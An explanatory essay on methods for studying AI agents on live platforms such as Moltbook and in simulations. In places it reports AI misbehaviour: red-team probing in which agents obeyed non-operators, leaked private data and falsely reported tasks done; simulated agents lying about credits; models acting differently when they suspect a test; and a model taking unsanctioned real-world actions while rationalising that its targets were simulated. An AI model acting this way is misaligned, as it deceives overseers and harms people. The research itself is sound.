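# Studying autonomous AI agents on live platforms without interference

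## What it means to observe agents without interfering

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act without a human approving each step. Since early 2026, large numbers of agents have posted, commented and voted on public websites, and researchers have tried to learn how agents behave by watching them there instead of running scripted tests. In a scripted test, the agent meets a situation that a researcher wrote, and its behaviour may depend on details that would never come up elsewhere. Watching agents on a live site removes the researcher's script, but other people still influence what the agents appear to do. Somebody chose each agent's personality, the website supplied a list of things to do, and a person may have typed the most striking posts by hand.

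### One agent and one forum

Most of the agents in this literature run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server, connects to a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, and takes requests through ordinary messaging apps. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and can give it instructions.

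Many operators sent their agents to Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, with votes, threaded comments and topic boards called submolts. Under its rules, only AI agents may post, but humans may read. Matt Schlicht opened it on January 28, 2026, and Meta agreed to buy it that March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site is still active, though far quieter than at its launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented between late January and October 6, 2026. The number active in a given week peaked near 124,000 and then fell by more than a factor of ten. By the end of the period, agents were publishing roughly 10,000 new posts a day. Moltbook's own count of registered agents, above 1.5 million, is an unreliable measure of its size because the security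 firm Wiz traced those accounts to about 17,000 people.

Suppose an operator wants her agent to join Moltbook in the forum's first week. She sends it a link to skill.md, a file on the site's server. The agent reads and saves the file, registers an account and sends her a link, and she confirms with a public tweet that the agent is hers. The file also contains instructions for the agent to add to its own checklist, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). Under these instructions, if four or more hours have passed since its last visit, the agent should fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, from the site, follow it and record the time.

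After that, OpenClaw wakes the agent on a timer called the heartbeat. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. At each heartbeat, the program sends the model a fixed prompt to read its checklist, follow it strictly, and reply with a set acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Most heartbeats don't lead to a visit to the forum. Once four hours have passed, a visit is due, and the agent downloads Moltbook's current instructions, reads the feed, and then comments, posts or does nothing.

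If the agent takes no action, OpenClaw discards its acknowledgement and nothing appears on the forum. Anyone who collects the agent's posts therefore can't tell from them how often it read the feed and chose not to write.

At each beat, before the model writes anything, OpenClaw puts several plain-text files in the prompt, including SOUL.md, which describes a personality, and AGENTS.md, which holds operating rules. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group, notes that the agent never chooses to read SOUL.md, because the text is already there. Text that an agent reads at every run is part of its standing instructions, whether it comes from Moltbook or the operator. The operator's files may also contain text the agent wrote, since an agent can rewrite its checklist when someone asks it to, and some operators let their agents edit SOUL.md.

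*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports that agents differ in underlying model, persona and autonomy, with most running on a schedule and some getting occasional guidance from a person. Published accounts disagree about memory. That paper describes memory files that build up from session to session, whereas *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory. Each may be right about some agents. By default, a heartbeat runs inside the agent's main conversation, with its history, but an operator can have every heartbeat start afresh.

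### Four ways to study such an agent

In a closed simulation, researchers build both the agents and the world around them. The best-known example, from 2023, put 25 agents in a small simulated town. A researcher could copy the operator's agent, give the copies different personalities, show them the same feed and repeat the exercise a thousand times. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, credits such experiments with scale, low cost and control, but points out that the low cost also makes it easy to swap the model, reword the prompt or redesign the study after seeing the result, and that readers will struggle to detect this. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register their plans before they start.

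Passive observation means recording what agents do without posting, voting, prompting or changing their surroundings. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from Moltbook this way over 40 days. A passive study of the operator's agent would record the text and time of each post, but not its SOUL.md or the messages she sends it.

A field experiment assigns conditions to some agents while they act on a live platform. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four agents differed only in their personality file, four in their language model and four in their operating rules, and one with default settings served as the comparison. They used Moltbook instead of a simulator so that their agents would meet agents that other people had set up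 and were running independently.

Finally, researchers can run a deployment, in which they set up agents, give them a job and access to live services, and study the logs, without assigning conditions to compare. Unlike passive observers, they can read everything the agents read. But they also operate the agents, which are pursuing goals the researchers gave them. These categories overlap. The thirteen agents on Moltbook were also a deployment, and the study was an experiment only because the agents were assigned differences to compare.

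These designs trade off two virtues. One is internal validity, which is how well a study rules out other explanations of its result. A confound threatens it, because a confound varies along with the supposed cause and could itself explain the result. Suppose the operator rewrites SOUL.md in early February to make her agent more talkative, and it starts posting more. The new personality may be the cause, but on February 5 Moltbook also shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes, and an agent that visits more often may post more often whatever its personality. A passive observer could not tell how much each change contributed to the rise. A researcher using a simulator could hold the interval fixed. Wilson and colleagues could not control Moltbook, so they ran all their agents on it in parallel, and any change to the site during the week reached every agent.

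Confounds can still affect comparisons between agents. Wilson and colleagues woke their default agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", but woke the four agents in the model comparison with an instruction simply to engage with the platform. A difference between the Gemini agent and the GPT 5.4 agent could therefore come from the model, the wording of the prompt, or both. Comparisons among the four avoid this problem because they shared a prompt, but with only one agent per condition, one agent's unusual week can be mistaken for an effect of its model.

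External validity is how far a result holds outside the setting in which it was found. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls it especially pressing for AI, because the systems change quickly and study conditions are often far from real use. Simulations are often doubted on these grounds. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that simulated worlds give agents goals, memory and social context designed to elicit social behaviour, whereas an agent on Moltbook works through a short checklist. But a study of a live platform also covers only one setting, and findings about Moltbook's population in February may not hold for the much smaller one in October, let alone for agents that answer a company's email.

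Passive studies also have difficulty establishing what population they describe. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts talk about identity, did not check that the accounts were non-human, and it limits its findings to text that its coding scheme flags as agent-like. It names the lack of a human comparison as its most important gap in external validity. Without the same analysis of a Reddit board, readers cannot tell whether a pattern on Moltbook is peculiar to agents or appears wherever people discuss AI news.

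In a natural experiment, researchers treat an outside event that affects some subjects differently from others as if they had assigned it themselves. At the start of February, a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and the site then cancelled every agent's login. Each agent could return only after its operator noticed and reconnected it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the shutdown to check a method that infers human control from the timing of posts. But researchers did not assign how quickly operators reconnected, and those who did so quickly may have differed in other ways, such as having something to sell. Li found more promotional content after the restart and concluded that commercially motivated operators had reconnected fastest.

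### How unscripted is unscripted?

Much of the public interest in Moltbook came from posts that seemed to be the agents' own idea. How unscripted an act is depends on how much of it a human wrote, ordered or specified in advance. Within days of the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* guessed that prompting ranged widely, from operators who say "Post about whatever you want" to operators who supply the text. It added that the text could not *all* be verbatim, since the comments came too fast for humans to be behind every one. The German broadcaster DW later reported this as a claim that *none* of it could be, a much stronger claim that does not follow from the speed of the comments.

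That range covers what operators say to their agents. Files exert influence as well, and adding them gives a scale with five levels, from the most human influence to the least:

1. A human writes the text. The operator dictates a post and the agent uploads it, or a person with the agent's access key posts directly and the agent plays no part.
2. A human orders this particular post. The operator types "write something about machine consciousness and put it up now", and the model finds the words. OpenClaw includes a command that wakes an agent at once with a message of the operator's choosing.
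3. The standing instructions name the topic. SOUL.md contains a line about caring deeply for machine consciousness, and the agent posts on it weeks later with no further request.
4. The platform's own file suggests it. The idea comes from text that Moltbook serves to every agent, and the operator may never have read it.
5. The agent has only a general role. Its files describe a helpful assistant with certain duties, and the subject of the post appears in none of them.

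It is hard to rule out that a person wrote any single post on Moltbook. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz, whose team found that anyone could pose as any agent on the site, said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Moltbook later added a puzzle meant to admit only machines, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model. This makes attribution, or establishing which agent, operator or company produced an act, difficult on the site. How much that matters depends on the research question. 10a Labs were looking for malicious instructions aimed at agents, such as requests for passwords, and they argue that these are dangerous whoever posted them. But a researcher studying whether agents take up religion unprompted needs to know who wrote the posts.

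Real cases also fall between the levels. Astral Codex Ten describes a test in which the blogger asked his own agent to take part in Moltbook but left the content open, and it wrote comments much like all the others. The test shows that a model can produce typical Moltbook prose without being told what to say, but it cannot show how any other post came about. Another agent, whose operator used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, took on the persona of a Muslim jurist on the forum, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a follow-up post. A general role may have been enough to produce that persona, but a reader who has not seen the agent's SOUL.md cannot rule out that the operator asked for a jurist.

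The fourth level is the easiest to overlook, because a post that nobody directly prompted can still follow the platform's suggestions. Suppose an agent's timer fires at four in the morning while its operator is asleep, and the agent visits Moltbook and posts a cheerful note about a spreadsheet it tidied for "my human". Nobody ordered the post, and nothing in SOUL.md concerns spreadsheets, but Moltbook's skill.md contained the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today". Li found "my human" language in 17.2 percent of posts before the shutdown and 4.4 percent after it, and classed it as suggested by the platform.

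The match in wording is good evidence for that label, but the fall after the shutdown is much weaker evidence. Li attributes the fall to a temporary disruption of the platform's suggestions, yet takes a similar drop in posts hostile to humanity after the restart as a sign that human operators had been behind those posts. The same kind of decline cannot support both explanations without other evidence to distinguish them. Li's counts also suggest that agents used the file's vocabulary far more often than they wrote about its subject, since only 0.33 percent of all posts matched the specific pattern of having helped one's human.

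Scripts of this kind can shape where agents post as well as what they write. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that every example of how to post used the same board, "general". That board received 63.4 percent of all posts. The examples may not explain the whole effect, because "general" is also one of five boards that every new agent joins by default. The crowding looks like a collective preference, but much of it probably comes from the site's design.

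### Who does the interfering

A researcher who only downloads posts adds nothing to what the agents read. Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents, however, posted and commented over about 5,000 sessions in the same feeds that other people's agents were reading. The effect on so large a site was probably slight, but a researcher who posts on a small forum could easily end up studying agents' replies to those posts.

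The platform interferes with agents far more than researchers do. A platform intervention is any change by a site's owner or moderator that alters what agents can do or what stays visible, and Moltbook made several in its first weeks. Even between changes, as 10a Labs point out, the site's ranking and feeds determine which posts an agent sees and can respond to. The larger risk is that agents follow instructions they fetch from the site. Two days after the launch, Willison described this arrangement as "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours" and hoped that the site's owner would never abuse it. Whoever controls the instruction file can redirect thousands of agents in an afternoon. "Without interfering" therefore describes only the researcher's conduct, since agents that no researcher has touched may still be following instructions that changed the day before.

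Human audiences also influence agents on Moltbook, even though people cannot officially vote or comment there. Agents can read the wider web. Astral Codex Ten mentions an agent's post about low-quality AI writing that referred to a tweet, and the blog's author confirmed that the tweet was real. When a screenshot of a post spreads, it brings attention and sometimes money (a cryptocurrency linked to the excitement over Moltbook rose by 1,800 percent). An operator who sees that happen has a reason to edit SOUL.md or ask the agent for a follow-up.

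The audience's influence is the hardest of these to reconstruct afterwards. Researchers can record their own posts, and archives preserve many of the platform's files. But when an operator sees a screenshot go viral and then writes to her agent in a private chat, the forum's record contains only the agent's next post.

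## Simulated societies and closed live laboratories

*Generative Agents*, a 2023 Stanford study, simulated a town of 25 agents, aiming for social behaviour that people would find believable. The agents kept a log of what happened to them, scored each entry for importance and periodically drew broader conclusions from the log. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) credit the study with pioneering this line of research.

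Researchers usually judged later simulations by their believability too. This is a weak standard, because every conversation in a simulated forum can sound natural even if the forum as a whole has too few regulars or has quarrels in the wrong places. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, cite reviews which found that most such studies rely on someone's impression of realism and nearly all report a single run. The team instead simulated a real forum 30 times and compared the results with the original.

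### Copying a real forum

The forum was the technology board of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit whose users leaned to the far right. Tomašević and colleagues took ten separate 30-day periods from its archive and found that a typical period had about 576 users, 618 opening posts and 665 comments, and that most newcomers soon left. They then calibrated the simulation, adjusting its population size, the rate at which agents joined and left, and the odds that an active agent would post or reply to match the archive.

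Each agent received a short persona with an age, an education level, one of four right-of-centre political outlooks, a few technical interests and a level of rudeness. All ran on an uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, because standard models' replies tend to be too polite for a quarrel. On its turn, an agent could do nothing or take one of two actions drawn at random from posting, commenting, reading, searching and sharing a link. The links came from a stock of 1,000 that people had posted on the real board. Agents had no memory between turns, and when replying in a thread they saw at most three earlier messages.

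The researchers compared the 30 simulated months with a separate set of 30 real ones. Toxicity in the table is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a text is toxic.

| Average over 30-day periods | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Different users | 610 | 591 |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
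| Toxicity of comments | 0.161 | about 0.19 |
| Opening posts by the most active 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Connected users who belong to the dense core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Pairs of users who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |

For opening posts, users and daily active users, the 99 percent confidence intervals for the simulation and Voat overlap. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for an average, given how much the individual months differ. The researchers had tuned the population and the posting odds to the same forum, which makes these matches less impressive. Overlap is also a lenient standard because Voat's interval for opening posts is wide, running from 495 to 642. The agents wrote 23 percent too many comments even though commenting was also tuned, partly because replies set off further replies.

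The bottom rows of the table are a harder test, because nobody set those quantities directly. On the real board, a handful of people dominated, and everyone else gathered around a small, tightly connected core. The simulated board had a much larger and looser core. Tomašević and colleagues link this difference to their design. An agent without memory can't recognise someone it argued with yesterday, and a cap of ten actions per turn limits how active any one agent can be.

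In the simulation, 99.6 percent of topics had a counterpart on Voat. This overlap was to be expected, because the personas drew their interests from a list of ten technical subjects and the links came from Voat itself. The agents' standing instructions also scripted some of the hostility. In a shorter trial with neutral personas, average toxicity fell by 47 percent. The researchers do not interpret the quarrels as something the agents came up with on their own, and the setup does not support that reading.

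In return, a simulation offers a chance to trace an effect to its cause. Agents in the same thread tended to use similar wording. On a live forum, that might reflect imitation, a shared subject or a growing friendship. In the simulation, the similarity weakened as messages grew further apart, then levelled off after three messages, which was as far back as an agent could read. The researchers concluded that the agents were echoing the messages they could see and had not adopted one another's style in any lasting way.

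They also warn that the technology board they chose was an easy case, because threads were short and most users came and went, which suits agents without memory. They expect the mismatches to grow in a larger community where people know one another.

### Thirty runs and one history

Language models generate text partly at random, and in a society of agents, one agent's chance remark on the first day changes what others read on the second. Two runs with identical settings can therefore end differently, and researchers can measure how much results vary only by repeating the run.

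Across the 30 Voat runs, the 99 percent interval for the average number of opening posts was 577 to 610. Such an interval extends about 2.76 × *s*/√30 on either side of the average, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs, so *s* is about 33 posts. Suppose a researcher changes how the feed ranks posts, runs the simulation once under each ranking, and finds 40 more opening posts under the new one. Two runs under the same ranking would differ by at least that much roughly four times in ten, so the result is close to worthless. Thirty runs under each ranking would be enough to tell whether a difference that large came from the ranking or from chance.

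Repeated runs only show how much a simulator's results vary by chance, though, and don't correct a simulator that is consistently wrong. The interval for the toxicity of simulated opening posts was narrow, from 0.107 to 0.124, but the real value was about a quarter of the simulated one.

Researchers can't repeat anything that happens on a live platform. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) contrasts closed simulations, where researchers design the environment, with open systems that are "historically contingent". Moltbook had one launch and one February shutdown. Zerhoudi and colleagues' 1.3 million posts are not independent observations, because the agents were reading and answering one another, and a single craze could influence thousands of posts. The large number of posts helps with questions about individual posts, but Moltbook is still only one example of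 how a society of agents develops.

Researchers can divide a long history into months, as the Voat study did, but real months differ for reasons besides chance. Judging by the widths of the two intervals, the number of opening posts varied more than four times as much between real months as between simulated ones. The extra variation may come partly from news events, the forum's growth and the departure of prolific users, but researchers cannot tell from the totals alone how much each contributed.

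Comparisons between models need repetition just as much. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and ran five copies of it for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In each of four copies, a single model ran all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, a lasting memory, more than 120 tools, and a town hall where a proposal passed with 70 percent of the vote. They could die by running out of energy or by a vote. The town received live weather and news, so it was not completely sealed off.

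The towns diverged within the first week. All ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived with no recorded crimes. They voted on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of their votes were in favour. The ten agents on Gemini 3 Flash also survived, but their crime count kept rising until the end. The agents on Grok 4.1 Fast turned to violence and arson, and all of them were dead within four days. The agents on GPT-5-mini committed few crimes, cast no votes and all died before the 15 days were up. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

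Akkil and colleagues caution against treating these results as judgments of the four models' general character. They ran each town several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but their figures come from one representative run per town, and they make no statistical claim about how the models rank. They also used the vendors' cheaper models and the same ten roles throughout. The repeated runs lend some support to the claim that the Grok town tends to collapse, but they don't show how much a figure such as the Claude town's 98 percent would vary from run to run.

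The agents committed their crimes using tools for punching, stealing and arson. The designers had supplied these tools, along with rules against using them. The towns differed in how readily their agents used the tools.

Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in the all-Grok town and in 0.4 percent in the mixed town, where they lived among other models. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours. That may well be right, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the all-Grok town lasted only four days, so the two rates cover very different lengths of time. Two of the mixed town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 violations, while the third committed hardly any. If agents on the same model can differ that much within one town, a single reported run is weak evidence of how neighbours affect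 a model's conduct.

The study's findings on lying are its most useful for anyone watching agents elsewhere. The crime-free Claude town had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases of an agent begging for credits and claiming to have none when the town's ledger showed it had some. The researchers had a language model flag suspicious messages, then compared every flag with the records. Of the 28 flags in the mixed town, 12 were confirmed, 7 were wrong and 9 were impossible to check. Some of the wrongly flagged messages were truthful reports of real thefts. A researcher who uses a model to label posts as deceptive on a public forum faces the same problem with false alarms, usually without a ledger to catch them.

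### What provocation can show

Simulated towns leave out the operator who gives an agent instructions and the strangers who write to it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues included both in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and memory files it could rewrite, and it could run commands freely. The agents talked with their operators, other researchers and sometimes one another on private Discord servers. The laboratory was closed to the public, but the agents used real email and the people interacting with them improvised.

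Twenty researchers then spent two weeks probing the agents and were encouraged to break them. The paper documents eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who were not their operators, disclosed private information, or reported a task as finished when it wasn't. In one case, a researcher asked somebody else's agent to keep a secret and then delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. Under continued pressure, it proposed resetting its mail account, asked for confirmation, received it, and lost access to its mail. The full log shows that a person pressed for the deletion and approved the reset, but anyone who saw only the final step might think the agent had wrecked its mailbox on its own initiative.

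Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how often agents fail like this. Such an estimate would require the number of comparable occasions on which an agent could have failed. The researchers chose occasions where they expected trouble, and they were free to change tactics when an agent refused. The eleven cases could have come from fifty attempts or five thousand. Even a complete count would show only how often determined experts succeed against agents whose setup ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

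A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. Security testing relies on this, since one way in is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. Passive observation can measure how often common behaviour occurs under ordinary conditions, but a rare failure may not occur during the study, so its absence from the record is poor evidence that the agent is incapable of it.

The agents in the laboratory rarely acted unprompted, even though they had heartbeats and could schedule their own jobs. This finding did not depend on provocation. Humans initiated most of what the agents did, and the agents usually asked their operators for detailed instructions, even when told to work autonomously. Even a simple instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took days of rewording, because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered.

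This is a reason for caution about Moltbook, where agents on the same software seemed to take a lot of initiative in the same month, but it is not decisive. Scheduled jobs in the laboratory often failed to run until an OpenClaw update on February 10, so some of the passivity may have been due to a software fault. The laboratory agents also had no equivalent of Moltbook's instruction files to prompt them.

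### Models that suspect a test

The main objection to laboratory results is that models may recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a model may state this awareness in its written reasoning, or the awareness may be visible only in the model's internal workings.

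The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warned in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

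That number is striking, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. The figure also needs to be compared with how often the model considers this during ordinary work. If the rates were the same, the figure would be little evidence that the model can tell tests from ordinary work.

An experiment that changes what the model believes is more informative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added opening line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work tentative,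 and it tested only one environment. Because the line announced the test outright, the result shows that being told about a test affects this model's behaviour, but not how well the model spots a test that nobody has announced.

Anthropic's audits address that question more directly. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. But cheema objects that the company says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

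A model could behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere, although people usually worry that it will behave better. An agent that thinks a simulated town is a game might set fire to a building because it believes nobody lives there, and the crime count would then overstate how much crime it would commit among real people. This problem affects the Voat simulation much less, because its model was openly playing a part and the researchers drew no conclusions about how it would act as itself.

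A live setting removes some of the cues that tell a model it is being tested. Researchers who only watch set no test for it to recognise, and an errand involving a real inbox looks less like a test than a puzzle with a planted temptation does. Still, some agents have mistaken the open internet for a simulation. During an AISI security test in July 2026 with internet access on, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

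Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. A model's claim that a situation isn't real may therefore be a rationalisation rather than the reason for its behaviour. The investigators recommend treating the bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure either way.

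Mistaken beliefs of this kind are part of what a study of deployed agents investigates. An agent that thinks the live web is a test will act on that belief, with real consequences, and its actions will appear in the record. Explaining those actions is harder. Researchers who run their own agents can search the written reasoning for signs of suspicion, though that reasoning may be misleading. An observer of Moltbook has only the posts, and an agent could treat the forum as an exercise for months without saying so publicly.

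## Recording Moltbook without posting on it

Researchers who study Moltbook work from copies of its posts, which they obtain through the site's API, an interface that lets a program request posts and comments as structured data. One public copy is the Moltbook Observatory Archive, described in a paper of the same name (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026). The release it describes covers 78 days, from January 27 to April 14, 2026, and contains 2,615,098 posts by 175,886 agents, along with 1,213,007 comments.

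### From the site to the archive

The archive is built by a collector, a program that only reads from Moltbook. Under its default settings, it requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes and saves each post's text, author, board, time, score and number of comments in a database. It fetches the comments themselves through separate requests. The collector also refreshes agents' profiles every 15 minutes, and every hour it updates its descriptions of the boards and records site-wide totals.

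A second program exports the database as one file per day. Scores and comment counts keep changing after a post appears, so each export also updates the values from the previous seven days. If a post has two records, the program keeps the later one.

Discarding the earlier record prevents double counting but loses the earlier values, and the export has no log of how much they changed. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, analysed nine early days of the same archive and found a top score of 730,718, for a post titled "NUCLEAR WAR". The highest score in the April release is 8,014. The higher score was already suspicious, since the dataset had only 27,269 agents and another post from those days included working code for casting many votes at once. Moltbook may have later corrected the scores or removed the posts, but the April release alone can't show which.

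The difference affects one of Zhang and colleagues' main findings, that posts attacking other agents scored six times as high as normal posts on average (309 against 51). They classed the site's four highest-scoring posts, which had about 2.8 million points in total, as attacks. Even if each of the 15,915 attacks they detected in posts and comments had been a separate post, those four would account for more than half of all the points that attack posts received. If someone inflated those four scores, that could explain much of the sixfold advantage.

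### Posts the collector missed

A collector that requests the newest 50 posts every two minutes can store at most 720 × 50 = 36,000 posts a day. The median day in March and April had 20,421 posts, and Gautam and colleagues judge coverage in those months to be nearly complete. They count 371,085 posts on February 9, so the collector could have captured at most 9.7 percent of that day's posts. About 515 posts would have arrived between requests, and the newest 50 would have covered only about the last 12 seconds of each interval.

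The limit can also make the collector miss posts on ordinary days. If 80 posts arrive within one interval, it loses 30 of them, even if the rest of the day is quiet.

The archive's totals don't quite fit this calculation. If days in March and April averaged close to the median, they contributed roughly 920,000 posts. That leaves about 1.7 million for the 33 days before March, or around 51,000 a day, which is well above the supposed maximum. The collector may have run faster than its default settings at times, or 371,085 may be the number of posts stored on February 9 rather than the number agents made that day. The estimate of under 10 percent is therefore uncertain.

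The record of comments is much less complete. Of the 728,759 posts listed as having at least one comment, only 173,157 (23.8 percent) have any comments in the archive. Even for those posts, some comments may be missing, since a post with 200 comments is counted if the archive has just one of them. The collector began gathering comments only on February 2, and the API's request limits restricted it after that.

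The collector loses a larger share of posts when the site is busiest, so the archive is not a representative sample. Busy periods differ from quiet ones because publicity brings newcomers and automated campaigns produce bursts of posts. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate posts from before February 1. The model rated 67 percent of posts harmful in the worst hour, during a surge of activity, whereas only 27 percent of all posts received any rating other than safe.

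Suppose 5 percent of 20,000 posts are harmful on a quiet day, and 60 percent of 360,000 on a busy one. The true share across both days is 57 percent. A collector that captures every post on the quiet day but only 36,000 on the busy one would give 40 percent. A researcher could correct this by counting each captured post from the busy day ten times, but only if they know that day's true total and the captured posts are typical of it.

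Weighting can't recover a missing post that mattered individually. Li traced several viral themes to the first agent to mention them, and a single earlier post missing from the data would change that result. Zhang and colleagues found that half of the boards with any posts lasted less than 1.8 hours, and missing posts can only make a board look shorter-lived. Missing replies make conversations look shallower, and missing posts lengthen the apparent gaps between an agent's posts, which is a problem for methods that use timing to look for human control.

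Gaps in the record do less harm when a researcher needs only a single case, for example to show that some posts contained requests for other agents' passwords.

### What counts as spam

Spam is hard to define on a forum where every post is supposed to be automated. Gautam and colleagues leave all posts in the archive and add labels, so each analyst can decide what to remove. They label a post as duplicate spam if the same agent used the same title more than once, which applies to 14.3 percent of posts. A similar rule identifies the 18.5 percent of comments that repeat text the same agent had posted elsewhere.

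They describe the rule for posts as 100 percent precise by definition. That is true for detecting repetition, but repetition isn't always spam. An agent that posts a different weather report every morning under the title "Daily update" would receive the label. The rule also applies to each agent name separately, so it can't reveal a campaign that uses many names. Zhang and colleagues found that one command for creating units of a cryptocurrency was posted 2,411 times under 136 names.

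Keyword rules are even looser. Gautam and colleagues' rules classify 64.1 percent of posts as related to cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues got 55.5 percent for the early days but warned that the site's name had inflated the figure, because "MOLT" was one of their keywords. It appeared in 44,094 posts, but only 35 posts explicitly discussed the token of that name.

Jiang and colleagues instead had a model assign each post to one category based on its main purpose. It put 9 percent of posts under economics and 10 percent under promotion. On 381 posts that people had also labelled, the model was correct 92 percent of the time. Part of the gap between 9 and 64 percent arises because a post can mention a subject without being mainly about it. The forum also changed. Jiang and colleagues' data end on January 31, while the archive covers 78 days, over which two boards devoted to creating tokens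 received 19.1 percent of all posts.

Labels based on meaning can miss spam because a single post doesn't show how many copies of it exist. One agent, Hackerclaw, wrote 4,535 nearly identical posts with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans", about a tenth of Jiang and colleagues' dataset. But the model labelled only 1,496 posts as spam, so at least two-thirds of Hackerclaw's posts must have gone into other categories.

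Analysts also have to decide whether to count posts or agents, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose each of the ten agents on a forum writes ten posts in the first week, and five of them devote four posts each to cryptocurrency. In the second week, one of those five sets up a script that publishes the same cryptocurrency advertisement 100 times, while the other nine agents write ten posts each on other subjects. The number of posts about cryptocurrency rises from 20 to 100, but the number of agents posting about it falls from five to one.

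| Measure of interest in cryptocurrency | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 190 (53%) |
| Share of agents | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Share of posts, counting repeats once | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1 of 91 (1%) |

Interest more than doubled when measured by posts but fell sharply when measured by agents. Measuring by posts is better for studying what a visitor to the forum would read, while measuring by agents is better for studying what agents tend to write about.

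In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, coders looked for posts that make strong claims about AI agents as a group, for example about their rights. They found such claims in 11.9 percent of posts about legal news and 3 percent of posts about no particular event. This difference is weak evidence that legal news prompts agents to assert a shared identity, because one author wrote 46 percent of the strong claims about legal news. In a regression designed for rare outcomes, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The most active tenth of authors wrote 78.1 percent of all posts in the 15 days studied.

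Counting agents doesn't fully solve the problem, because one person can run many. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or matching hours of activity, in 13.7 percent of agents. One family of numbered names had 141 members, which may all have been run by one operator.

Filters can also change a dataset far more than their descriptions suggest. De Marzo and colleagues exclude whole discussions that appear flooded, meaning that fewer than half of the stored comments are unique or fewer than a fifth come from different authors. This filter removed 4.3 percent of posts in the February version of their paper. In the October version it removed only 0.8 percent, but those posts held about half of all the stored comments. Applying the filter there would barely affect a study of posts but would greatly change how the forum looked in a study of comments.

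### Why studies of the same site disagree

Even basic counts of Moltbook posts differ widely between studies. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,040 posts from a 12-day period. De Marzo and colleagues had about 18 times as many from the same period. Another dataset, *MoltNet*, is organised by agent rather than by post and tracks 148,000 agents over a month.

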